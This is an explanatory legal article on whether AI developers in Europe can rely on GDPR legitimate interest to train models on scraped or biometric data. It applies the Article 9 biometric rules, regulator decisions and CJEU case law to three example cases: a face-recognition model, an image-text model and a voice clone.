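# Legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI models on biometric and scraped personal data in Europe

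## What the GDPR requires and how models learn from faces and voices

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Any organisation that collects or uses this information needs one of six legal bases, and developers of AI models mostly choose the last, "legitimate interest". It lets them train on people's data without asking first, as long as they pass a three-step test that ends by weighing their interest against those people's rights. Training on faces and voices is harder to justify because Article 9 of the GDPR separately forbids the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. National regulators have also not always agreed on whether a finished model still holds data about the people it learned from.

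### Personal data and who answers for it

Article 4 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex, 2016, consolidated text) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and calls that person the data subject. A person can be identifiable without being named. An online identifier, a location or a physical feature is enough if it allows somebody to pick the person out, directly or indirectly. A photograph of a passer-by can therefore be personal data, and so can an unlabelled voice clip. The law protects only living people. It also defines "processing" broadly, to include collecting, storing, altering, combining and even erasing data.

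The controller is the organisation that decides the purposes and means of the processing. *AI system development*, guidance from the French data protection regulator CNIL, calls these the "why" and the "how". A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

Web scraping, the automated collection of large amounts of data from websites, often involves more than one company, and it isn't always obvious which of them is the controller. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree common positions, addresses this in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping* (2026), a draft about generative AI that it released for public consultation in July 2026. If an AI developer hires a scraper and tells it which sources and categories of data to collect, the developer will generally be the controller and the scraper may be only a processor.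 If the developer instead uses a dataset that somebody else has already scraped, each is responsible for its own processing, and the scraper is in principle not responsible for the re-use. Two organisations that plan the scraping and the model together are joint controllers. So a laboratory that publishes a face dataset and a company that downloads it for training each need their own legal basis.

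The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), on AI models, distinguishes between first-party and third-party data. First-party data is collected by the controller from the data subjects themselves, such as posts on its own social network. Third-party data comes from elsewhere, such as a data broker or web scraping, so the developer usually has no relationship with the people concerned and often no way to reach them.

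The GDPR can apply to companies based outside Europe. It covers processing in the context of the activities of any establishment in the EU, wherever the servers are. It also covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

### Which authority leads

Every member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that can demand information, order the erasure of data, ban processing and impose fines. A company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, an arrangement known as the one-stop-shop. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides the purposes and means of processing and can have those decisions carried out, that office is the main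 establishment instead. Ireland's regulator oversees many of the largest American technology companies because they have their headquarters in Dublin (Euronews, 2024).

The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB for a binding decision, which initially requires a two-thirds majority. The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. It also issues opinions and guidelines, which carry less force than its binding decisions. However, an authority must take "utmost account" of an opinion on its own draft decision, and if it departs from that opinion, the matter can go to the EDPB for a binding decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final interpretation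 of the GDPR, which binds national courts and regulators.

The Irish authority used this mechanism to request Opinion 28/2024 in September 2024, noting that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The Board adopted the opinion that December.

The one-stop-shop has a limit that matters for AI companies run from abroad. In the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), the Board concluded that a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it really takes the decisions about the processing and has the power to implement them. The burden of proof lies with the company. If executives in California decide what goes into the training data, a regional head office in Dublin or Paris does not by itself give the company a single regulator, and several national authorities can pursue it separately. (The Board left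 aside companies with only one establishment in the EU.)

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it, but the two versions remain nearly identical. One difference is that the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has had no Article 56, the provision on lead authorities, since the end of 2020. A developer active in both markets therefore answers to the British regulator as well as to its lead authority in the EU.

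### The six legal bases

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data:

- (a) Consent: the person has agreed to the processing for one or more specific purposes.
- (b) Contract: the organisation needs the data to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps that the person requested before signing one.
- (c) Legal obligation: a law that binds the controller makes the processing necessary.
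- (d) Vital interests: the processing is necessary to protect the vital interests of the person or of somebody else.
- (e) Public task: the controller needs the data for a task in the public interest or to exercise official authority.
- (f) Legitimate interest: the controller or a third party needs the data for a legitimate interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not override it.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, but private companies can. Fortune (2024) reported that the big AI companies have generally done so for training. It called legitimate interest the vaguest of the GDPR's legal bases and said it was popular because none of the others applies.

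Under the GDPR, valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the French regulator CNIL considers that developers often cannot obtain it for online data, because they have no contact with the people concerned and have trouble identifying them. According to the EDPB, putting data on an open web page is not consent to scraping for a particular purpose, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file, which website owners use to tell crawlers to stay away.

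The other obstacle to relying on consent is that people may withdraw it at any time, and the GDPR requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. A developer can delete one person's photographs from a folder, but the EDPB accepts that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. CNIL advises controllers who cannot guarantee the right of withdrawal to choose another legal basis.

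Developers cannot rely on contract for scraped data, because it requires a valid agreement with the data subject and processing that is objectively necessary to perform it, and someone whose photos a crawler has copied has no such agreement with the developer. Legal obligation rarely helps either, because statutes are seldom specific enough to require anyone to build an AI system.

Developers can still rely on consent or contract for first-party data. For example, a studio that hires an actor to record a voice can ask for consent or write the training into the contract. The EDPB does not rank the GDPR's six legal bases, so legitimate interest has the same legal standing as the others. CNIL expects it to be the most common choice for AI development (*Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2026). Developers may turn to it because consent is difficult to get, but they still have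 to pass the legitimate interest test. If they fail it and no other basis applies, the processing is unlawful.

### From examples to parameters

Most current AI models are neural networks, which compute their output through layers of simple arithmetic using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The parameters start out more or less random. The developer feeds in an example, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the network computes an output. The training program measures how far this output is from the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, each step replaces a parameter w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After millions of such steps, the network gives good answers to inputs that were not in its training data.

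The developer can then delete the examples, because the model needs only the file of parameters to run. That file has no row for each person in the training data. The EDPB says parameters represent statistical relationships between the training data, but adds that information about individuals may remain "absorbed" in them and that someone may be able to extract it. The Board calls everything up to the end of training the development phase, and everything done with the model afterwards the deployment phase. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

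### A face as a list of numbers

Face recognition systems compare embeddings rather than the pictures themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026), which covers recognising faces from the side, describes a typical sequence. One network finds the face in the image, and the system estimates which way the head is turned. A second network then converts the cropped face into 512 numbers, and the system compares these with the lists it has stored.

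The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x and y are the two lists. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means that the faces are more likely to belong to the same person. The operator sets a threshold above which the system returns a match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system for live camera feeds, uses a threshold of 0.35, chosen by experiment. Each of its lists takes about 2 kilobytes of memory, so a million enrolled people would need about 2 gigabytes.

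The threshold matters because a search always has a nearest face, whether or not the right person is on file. For *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), researchers removed every picture of a suspect from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images, then searched for that suspect. Each search produced a closest lookalike, which they placed in a photo lineup.

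A network has to learn to produce useful lists of numbers. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) describes the aim as high similarity among photographs of one person and low similarity between different people. Training towards this aim requires information about which photographs show the same person, which is why developers want pictures with names attached. According to *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), a face-recognition dataset needs only faces and their identities, but labelling random faces from the internet is close to impossible. The researchers therefore started from a list of celebrities on the film website IMDb.

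A working system involves a training set, a network and a gallery, and the legal arguments depend on distinguishing them. The training set is the photographs used to set the network's parameters. The network consists of those parameters and turns any face into numbers, including faces that were never in the training set. The gallery is the store of embeddings, each linked to an identity, that an operator searches. Each entry is a biometric template, a record kept to recognise the person it describes.

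The people in the training set and the people in the gallery need not overlap, and different organisations may hold the two datasets. The lineup researchers used an already trained network to compute their own galleries. A gallery can also change while the network stays fixed. In *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, the system adds a new embedding to a person's file after a successful recognition, unless it is nearly identical to one already there (a similarity above 0.985), and it never discards the original.

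If the operator removes someone's entries from the gallery, the system can no longer name that person, but if the developer deletes the same person's photographs from the training set after training, the network does not change.

### Three running cases

Case A is a face-recognition model trained on scraped, named photographs. Such datasets have grown quickly. The 2014 team began with about 38,000 celebrities, and *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) lists a later collection, MS-Celeb-1M, with ten million images of 100,000 people. For *WebFace260M* (2021), researchers took celebrity names from IMDb and the database Freebase, downloaded up to 200 pictures per name through Google's image search, and collected 260 million faces under 4 million identities. Their cleaned version holds 42 million images of 2 million people. *WebFace260M* (2022) reports birth dates going back to 1846,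 so some of these people are dead and the GDPR does not protect them. The developer in case A collects photographs and names, then computes face crops, embeddings and parameters. The common ArcFace method also maintains one reference list of numbers per named person during training. Developers usually discard these lists at the end but keep the network and often the dataset. A gallery is created only when somebody uses the network to search for people.

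Case B is an image-and-text foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Its developer collects pictures and their captions through what the EDPB calls untargeted scraping, in which software follows every link it finds and adds the new pages to its queue. The developer is not looking for faces, but many pictures on the web contain them, and some captions include names. The Board warns that this method leaves the controller with limited knowledge of what personal data it has. Training produces parameters that connect images with words, and any embeddings computed along the way describe whole pictures, including any faces in them. The developer keeps the parameters and perhaps the dataset, but does not build a gallery.

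In Case C, a developer fine-tunes a speech model to mimic the voice of one known person. The base model has learned from many speakers. The developer then collects recordings of that person, either first-party, from a studio session, or third-party, from podcasts and videos. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, and many systems also compute an embedding of the speaker's voice. The developer may delete the recordings and keep only the tuned model, but the model's purpose is to reproduce that voice. The EDPB uses almost exactly this example for a model that cannot count as anonymous.

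## When a photograph or a voice recording becomes biometric data

Whether the GDPR's biometric rules apply to a photograph of someone's face depends on what the developer does with it and why. Storing the photograph is not enough, however sharp it is. Under Article 4(14), personal data become biometric data when they result from "specific technical processing" of someone's bodily or behavioural traits and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 is narrower, and forbids processing biometric data only "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". *Position* (Marshalkin, 2026), a paper on software that estimates people's ages, describes Article 4(14) as a test of what the data can do and Article 9 as a test of what the controller is using them for.

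Some biometric data are not special-category data, the sensitive data that nobody may process without an exception under Article 9. A developer can still rely on legitimate interest to use biometric data outside that category. Once Article 9 applies, legitimate interest is not enough. The developer will then usually need explicit consent, as *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes.

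### The conditions in Article 4(14)

The data must concern a bodily or behavioural trait, and whether it does is rarely in doubt. Faces, fingerprints and voices qualify, as do habits such as the way someone walks or types.

"Specific technical processing" is harder, because the GDPR does not define it. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the phrase in its *Biometric data guidance* (2024) to software that extracts features from a picture or recording. *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2022) interprets it the same way. On this reading, taking and storing a photograph does not count. The European Commission's original proposal had no such condition and would have covered any data about bodily traits that allow unique identification, with facial images as an example.

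The final text kept that example, which seems to conflict with Recital 51, one of the explanatory passages before the GDPR's articles. Under that recital, photographs are biometric data only when processed by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. *Facial images as a unique biometric identifier in EU law* reconciles the two by separating simple photographs from facial images that software has processed for recognition.

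The last condition, unique identification, depends on whether the data can identify a person. The controller's intentions are irrelevant at this stage. The ICO sets a higher bar here than for personal data in general. Data can be personal even if somebody needs other records to work out who the person is, but biometric data must single the person out accurately without other records.

The ICO gives the example of an employer who records a meeting and can tell from the voices who is speaking. The recording is personal data, but it isn't biometric data, because nobody has processed the voices. The employer then buys software that stores a template of each participant's voice and uses it to attribute the transcript to speakers. Every stage of that process involves biometric data, and Article 9 also applies because the aim is to identify who spoke.

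### From a stored photograph to a template

A single photograph in a face-recognition project goes through four stages:

1. The developer stores the photograph. With a name attached it is plainly personal data, but nobody has measured the face, so it is not biometric data.
2. Software finds the face and crops it. The result is still a picture. The EDPB takes the view that merely detecting faces does not necessarily amount to facial recognition (EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), written for police forces).
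3. A network converts the crop into an embedding. This is feature extraction, so the technical condition is met. The embedding is biometric data if the numbers are good enough to single the person out. It makes no difference that they may exist for only a fraction of a second, since the ICO counts information "regardless of how long it exists for".
4. An operator keeps the embedding as a template and compares new faces with it. The purpose is now identification, and Article 9 applies.

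The EDPB and the ICO both apply Article 9 to database searches and to one-to-one checks, such as those at passport gates. Bisztray and colleagues cite the legal scholars Bygrave and Tosoni, who read Article 9 as excluding one-to-one checks. A search falls under Article 9 even when it finds no match. In the EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a hotel uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to this, but the hotel also needs consent from every other guest whose face the cameras process.

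The third stage depends on the network, and the GDPR sets no error rate. Marshalkin tested 14 models on pairs of photographs, with each model set to wrongly match 1% of pairs showing different people. On the easiest set of photographs, the face-recognition model ArcFace missed 0.23% of the true matches. Two recent general-purpose vision models missed 20.8% and 37.5%, and the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. With false matches limited to 0.01%, the maximum in US federal identity guidelines, the two general-purpose models missed 57% and 71%. Marshalkin, who works for a company that sells one of the age estimators, concludes that such software does not produce biometric data.

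General-purpose models can do much better than that. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, tested 41 models on faces and irises without extra training. On the same easy photographs, at the same 1% setting, they reached a true match rate of 96.77%. Performance also depends on the task. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) translated embeddings from one general-purpose model into the format of another. For some pairs of models, the closest entry belonged to the right person up to 98% of the time. But at a false match rate of 0.1%, most pairs caught fewer than 15% of the true matches. So the same embedding can look biometric when it is used to rank candidates and fail when it has to confirm a match.

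There is little doubt that networks built to recognise faces process biometric data, even if the developer strips out the names. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) translated face-recognition embeddings into the format of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and used CLIP to pick a name from 500 candidates. The name was right 61% of the time with one recognition network and 16.7% with ArcFace, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

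### Whether training counts as identification

The dispute is about the embeddings that a network computes during training, which the training program uses to adjust the parameters and then discards. If computing and using them in this way is processing "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", legitimate interest alone is not a sufficient legal basis for the project.

Training a recognition model is arguably not identification, because the developer already knows who everyone in the data is. Training sets the model's parameters without revealing anyone's identity, and the finished model will mostly recognise other people. *Using Open-Source Image Datasets for Research* (Zanol, Pfister and Fleisch, 2023) treats collecting face data and training a model as separate processing activities that need separate assessment. It separates them to work out who the controller is, but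 if the separation also holds for purpose, a model's later use does not automatically make its training a form of identification. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large scraped dataset, argues similarly that, under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, training makes no direct decision about the people in the data, although later use of the model might.

Regulators' decisions about classification also support this view. Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, Article 9 does not cover a shop camera that only estimates customers' age and gender and creates no templates to identify them. In 2022 the ICO reached the same result for the age-estimation company Yoti, although it left open whether the software produces biometric data under Article 4(14). Bisztray and colleagues go further and conclude that data from the training phase of a classifier will mostly not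 be biometric data, which they regard as a loophole. However, none of these examples involves a model built to recognise people, so they help the developer of a face-recognition model less than they seem to.

The argument for treating photographs used to train a face recognition model as biometric data begins with how the model learns. In the ArcFace method, the error depends on whether the network assigns each face to the right person out of everyone in the set, so training is a recognition exercise with a known answer, repeated millions of times. Testing is even closer to recognition in practice, since developers check a finished model by having it decide whether two photographs show the same person.

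The wording also supports this view. Article 4(14) refers to identifying "that natural person", meaning the person the data describe, whereas Article 9 refers only to "a natural person". Read literally, Article 9's ban therefore covers a developer who processes one person's biometric data so that a system can recognise somebody else.

Regulators have also considered the purpose of a whole service rather than a single component. The Spanish authority fined a digital identity company €950,000, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The company argued that its software only estimated age, but the authority rejected this because the app also stored a facial template and later used it to check that the same person had returned. The ICO comes closest to addressing training. Its guidance illustrates Article 9's research exception with a company that trains and tests a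 face-recognition system on a diverse set of biometric samples to reduce bias. The company would not need an exception if training fell outside Article 9. *Privacy-friendly Synthetic Data for the Development of Face Morphing Attack Detectors* (2022) makes the same assumption, giving the need for an exception as a reason to train on artificial faces.

The second case looks stronger for a model built to recognise people. It is hard to name any purpose for training one other than recognition, and the argument about separate activities mainly shows that the identification happens later. But the ICO's example supports this case only by implication, and the ICO is a regulator outside the EU whose *Biometric recognition* guidance is under review after a change in British law. The EDPB's two sets of guidelines are about cameras and police searches, and its 2024 opinion on AI models did not cover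 Article 9. A developer who trains a face-recognition model on legitimate interest alone therefore risks the narrower reading being wrong.

### The AI Act's wider definition

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, defines biometric data in Article 3(34). The definition repeats the GDPR's words about technical processing and bodily characteristics but omits the condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification. The Act also has a category for systems that use biometric data to sort people into groups, including age groups.

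*Recital (14)* of the Act makes this less clear. It requires the Act's definition to be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's, which would bring back the missing condition, but it also lists categorisation and emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data. Software that guesses age or mood from a face can therefore probably count as using biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. This does not widen Article 9, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules unchanged, so a developer has to apply the two definitions separately.

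### Images that are sensitive for another reason

Article 9 also covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The condition about identification does not apply to these categories, so a photograph can be special-category data even if nobody computes an embedding from it.

Opinions differ on how far the ban on processing special category data covers facial images. In *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023), researchers assembling a face dataset concluded that facial images in general fall under the ban, partly because they show ethnicity. Legal writers tend to be more careful. According to *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), age estimation does not identify anybody, but a face may disclose ethnic origin, an illness or a disability and therefore deserves stronger protection. For the ICO, the answer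 depends on whether the controller intends to infer such information.

The CJEU does not require that intention. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned the director of a publicly funded Lithuanian body who had not filed a declaration of private interests. The declaration would have been published online with the name of the director's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the director's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that allows such a deduction counts as processing special-category data. In a 2023 judgment concerning Meta, it added that this applies whether or not the controller set out to obtain sensitive information. The ICO's position is therefore a poor guide for developers in the EU.

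The Court's reasoning needs a limit, because if visible skin colour were enough, almost every portrait would be special-category data. Under Recital 51, photographs should not routinely be treated that way. The EDPB's examples for cameras suggest a middle course. Footage of somebody in a wheelchair or wearing glasses isn't automatically special-category data, but footage from which a viewer could deduce the political opinions of identifiable people at a demonstration is. The Board adopted those examples in 2020, before the Lithuanian case, and they would be harder to defend today, especially the wheelchair one. Captions and surroundings probably matter most. A portrait that reveals little about religion by itself reveals a lot when captioned with a name and the word "baptism".

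### How the three cases come out

In case A (the face-recognition model), the stored photographs and the crops are not biometric data, but the embeddings almost certainly are, because such networks tell people apart so reliably. For the reasons above, Article 9 probably applies to the training, though the guidelines do not make that certain. Article 9 certainly applies to anyone who then builds a gallery. The European regulators that fined the face-search company Clearview AI treated its stored embeddings as biometric data.

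Case B, the image-and-text model, probably stays outside the biometric part of Article 9, because its developer is not trying to recognise anybody and the embeddings describe whole pictures. It is much less clear whether the embeddings meet the Article 4(14) definition, since the test results above range from poor to very good depending on the model and the threshold. Marshalkin found that a small add-on trained with identity labels cut one general-purpose model's missed matches from 37% to 3% on the easy photographs. Marshalkin regards the model with the add-on as a new system, which seems right, and whoever trains that add-on moves into case A. Case B has another problem, because a dataset of millions of captioned web pictures will almost certainly include some that reveal a named person's health, religion or sexual orientation, and the CJEU has a strict rule for datasets that mix sensitive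 and ordinary data.

In case C, the voice clone, the recordings are not biometric data until software extracts features from them. A speaker embedding is very likely biometric data. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), researchers in Japan identified professional voice actors from their embeddings with up to 97.3% accuracy. They warned that replacing the actors' names with codes would not anonymise the embeddings, because anyone could match them against public recordings.

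In case C, the developer fine-tunes the model to reproduce a voice and already knows whose it is. This is probably not identification under the wording of Article 9, but the answer is less certain than in case B because the developer deliberately captures what makes one person's voice distinctive. The base model may add to the uncertainty. *The Model Hears You* (2025) found that language models that process sound directly can infer who is speaking, and warned that this could make Article 9 apply.

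Verifying a speaker's consent can bring a voice recording under Article 9. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish text-to-speech system, requires a live reading before it makes a professional clone, and software compares that reading with the uploaded voice. Because this is a one-to-one comparison, Article 9 applies on the EDPB's interpretation, even though the system never stores the embeddings. The developers ask for separate consent to the comparison. For instant clones there is no live check, and they rely on the user's word that the speaker has agreed.

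## The separate ban on biometric data and its exceptions

To process special-category data under the GDPR, a developer needs both one of the six legal bases in Article 6 and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). Legitimate interest is one of the legal bases but not one of the exceptions. A developer could therefore show that its interest in building a face-recognition model is genuine and outweighs the rights of the people in the photographs, and still be breaking the law if no Article 9(2) exception applies.

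The CJEU confirmed in Case C-667/21, decided in December 2023, that a controller needs both an exception to the ban and a legal basis in Article 6. A German medical service that assesses sick employees for health insurers had prepared a report on one of its own staff. The Court held that the occupational medicine exception could lift the ban on using health data, but that the service still needed a legal basis in Article 6. The EDPB applies the same rule to web scraping in its draft guidelines on generative AI.

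Korff (2024), in *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*, argues that legitimate interest is even less useful here than the EDPB implies. Most of the exceptions are stricter versions of other legal bases. Explicit consent, for example, is a stricter form of consent, and the exceptions for health care and employment go with legal obligations and public tasks. Korff was responding to the EDPB's October 2024 guidelines on legitimate interest, which call the exceptions "additional conditions" and so suggest that a developer can start from legitimate interest and add whichever exception fits.

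Korff counts only three exceptions that leave room for legitimate interest. They cover data about the members of political, religious and similar bodies, data a controller needs for legal claims, and data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This count is probably slightly too low, because nothing in the GDPR's text prevents a private laboratory from combining legitimate interest with the research exception.

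### The ten exceptions

Article 9(2) lifts the ban in these situations:

- (a) Explicit consent: the person has explicitly agreed to the processing for one or more specified purposes. EU or national law can rule this option out.
- (b) Employment and social security: the controller or the data subject has obligations or rights in this field, and a law or collective agreement authorises the processing.
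- (c) Vital interests: the processing is necessary to protect somebody's vital interests, and the data subject is incapable of consenting.
- (d) Membership bodies: a non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim uses data about its members, former members or regular contacts, and does not pass them on without consent.
- (e) Public data: the data subject has manifestly made the data public.
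- (f) Legal claims: somebody needs the data to bring or defend a claim, or a court needs them for its work.
- (g) Substantial public interest: an EU or national law provides for the processing and includes safeguards.
- (h) Health and social care: this includes diagnosis, treatment and judging whether an employee is fit to work.
- (i) Public health: the processing serves a public interest such as protection against serious cross-border threats.
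- (j) Archiving, research and statistics: an EU or national law provides for the processing and includes safeguards.

Exceptions (g), (i) and (j) require a basis in a separate law, so a developer cannot rely on the GDPR alone to use them. Several of the others are irrelevant to training a model on strangers' faces and voices. In practice, a developer will consider explicit consent, public data, research, and an allowance in the AI Act for correcting bias, which relies on exception (g). The Commission has proposed further exceptions, which are not yet law.

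### Explicit consent

Consent under Article 9 must be explicit as well as meet the usual requirements for consent. A developer can realistically get it in case C, the voice clone, by working with the speaker, who can sign a statement covering the recordings, the speaker embedding and the uses of the cloned voice. A developer who takes the voice from podcasts has no such consent, and may also lack a legal basis under Article 6. In one of the EDPB's examples, an organisation collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, but does nothing to protect the recordings or limit misuse. The Board says the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

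The developers in case A (the face-recognition model) and case B (the image-and-text model) cannot obtain either explicit or ordinary consent, because they have no contact with the people in their pictures.

Withdrawal of consent causes more trouble for biometric data than for ordinary data. CNIL advises controllers who cannot honour a withdrawal to choose another legal basis, but if Article 9 applies, there may be no other exception to choose. A developer who trains on biometric data with explicit consent therefore needs a plan for handling withdrawals. In case C, it can delete the fine-tuned model and keep the base model. If thousands of volunteers' faces were used to train one network, the developer may have to retrain it without the data of the person who withdrew.

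### Consent from a company's own users

Companies with their own users can at least ask them, but two recent cases show how they can get this wrong.

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the digital identity company Yoti €950,000. Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Agency imposed a total fine of EUR 950'000* (2026) dates the decision to 10 March 2026. Users of Yoti's app scan their face and an identity document to set up an account. The trade publication PPC Land reported that €500,000 of the fine was for unlawful processing of biometric data under Article 9, and €200,000 was for invalid consent to research and development. The remaining €250,000 was for keeping data too long.

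The research and development part concerned settings that let the company use people's data for research, analytics and internal development. According to datenschutz notizen, these settings were on by default, so the company would use the data unless the person found and changed them. Valid consent requires a clear affirmative action, and leaving a default setting unchanged does not count. The blog adds that this applies particularly to sensitive data such as biometrics, and to services that minors may use.

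The ruling concerns how Yoti asked for permission. It does not establish that all training on faces needs an Article 9 exception, because the larger fine concerned the templates that the app uses to recognise returning customers. Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* also links the Article 9 finding to the matching of users who have already uploaded an identity document. The decision is not final, as Yoti has appealed, and the regulator has confirmed that the fine is on hold in the meantime (MLex's *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended*).

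The other case concerns World, formerly Worldcoin, a project that aims to prove that its users are real and distinct people. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, photographs people's eyes with a device called the Orb and converts the images into an iris code. In March 2024 the AEPD temporarily banned this in Spain, after complaints that the project gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. That December the Bavarian authority, which led the European investigation because the company's EU base is in Bavaria, ordered the project to offer a proper deletion procedure, erase some data collected without a sufficient legal basis, and obtain explicit consent for certain steps. The project appealed.

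In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it was about to reopen in Spain, starting with Barcelona. It had redesigned the system so that users held their own biometric data, and it argued that Article 9 did not apply because it did not aim to identify anyone. The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning, rejects that argument, at least provisionally. The company uses the iris code to check that a person has not registered before, and the authority thought this probably made the code biometric data. It also doubted that users really controlled data they could reach only through the company's app.

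Under the warning, the company needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2). If the exception is consent, both the consent and the age check must meet the GDPR's standards. The AEPD could not find the legal basis, the exception or an explanation of people's rights over their biometric data in the company's privacy documents. It did not decide whether a reward can undermine consent, although the company planned to replace its earlier token payments with benefits such as digital subscriptions. That question will probably come up again, because consent must be freely given. Derecho Artificial (2026), a Spanish legal report on both authorities' actions, treats freely given consent as a condition of lawful processing.

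A warning requires only that the planned processing might break the law, so this one carries less weight than a fine, but its reasoning is still relevant to case A. The iris check does not use a name. If telling one person apart from everybody else is enough for the ban to apply, a developer gains little by removing the names from its face dataset.

Some companies put model training into their terms of service. Korff thinks these clauses break the GDPR, because a dating or gaming app can work without training a model on its users' data. The Belgian and French regulators have treated training as a separate purpose that can rest on legitimate interest, a view Korff calls "disingenuous and wrong". Even if the regulators are right, their view covers only the Article 6 basis, and a company that makes templates from its users' faces or voices to recognise them also needs an exception to the ban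 on biometric data.

### Data that people have made public

The CJEU has narrowly interpreted exception (e), which seems the most natural one for scrapers. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the German competition authority had challenged Meta's collection of data about its users' activity elsewhere on the web, including visits to sites that touch on health or politics. The Court held that merely visiting such a site does not make the visit public, and that clicking a "Like" or "Share" button does not automatically do so either. The person must have explicitly chosen beforehand, knowing all the facts, to open the information to an unlimited number of people. Under paragraph 77, the test is whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

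The test therefore depends on who published the data and what they intended, and a scraper usually knows neither. For example, newspapers publish photographs of demonstrations online, not the demonstrators themselves. Similarly, most celebrity pictures on film websites come from photographers, studios and fans.

The Court limited the exception further in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, October 2024). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna to criticise Facebook's use of his data. The discussion was streamed and later posted on YouTube. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made the fact public, and left that for the Austrian court to check. But it held that this would not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation. Korff concludes that a person's openness about a sensitive matter does not permit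 its use to train an AI model. That goes further than the judgment, which concerned the use of data from other sources for personalised advertising.

The *Schrems* reasoning fits faces fairly well, because somebody who posts a selfie publishes the photograph but not the embedding that a developer produces from it. The EDPB took the same view in its 2022 guidelines on facial recognition by the police, where it wrote that making a photograph public does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. On that view, the exception fails in case A even for people who uploaded their own pictures. It also fails for the speaker embedding in case C, to the extent that Article 9 covers it, even if the speaker publishes a weekly podcast.

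Case B is different because the sensitive information is usually in the picture or the caption. If a woman posts a photograph of her own baptism on an open blog and says what it shows, she has very likely made her religion public. The developer can use that picture under exception (e), but not a relative's post of the same ceremony, and a crawler cannot reliably tell the two apart.

### Research and bias correction

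The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and national laws differ. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows research on special-category data without consent if it is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh the data subject's. This is harder to meet than the legitimate interest test, which the controller fails only if the data subject's interests override its own. Article 89 of the GDPR adds safeguards such as using as little data as possible and pseudonymising it (replacing names and other direct identifiers).

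A university group in case A might meet these conditions if it studied, for example, why recognition systems fail more often on some faces. A company that downloads the group's dataset would have to show that its own work is research. That will be difficult for an ordinary commercial product or for a commercial voice clone in case C.

Case B has a more awkward problem, because the research exception covers only necessary processing and the developer does not need to know anybody's religion or illnesses to train an image-and-text model. Its best defence is that the sensitive data are there by accident, but that makes it hard to argue that they are necessary.

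The AI Act's allowance for bias correction, by contrast, covers only data that a developer uses deliberately. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also control and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended the allowance to other AI systems and models and kept the strict necessity requirement.

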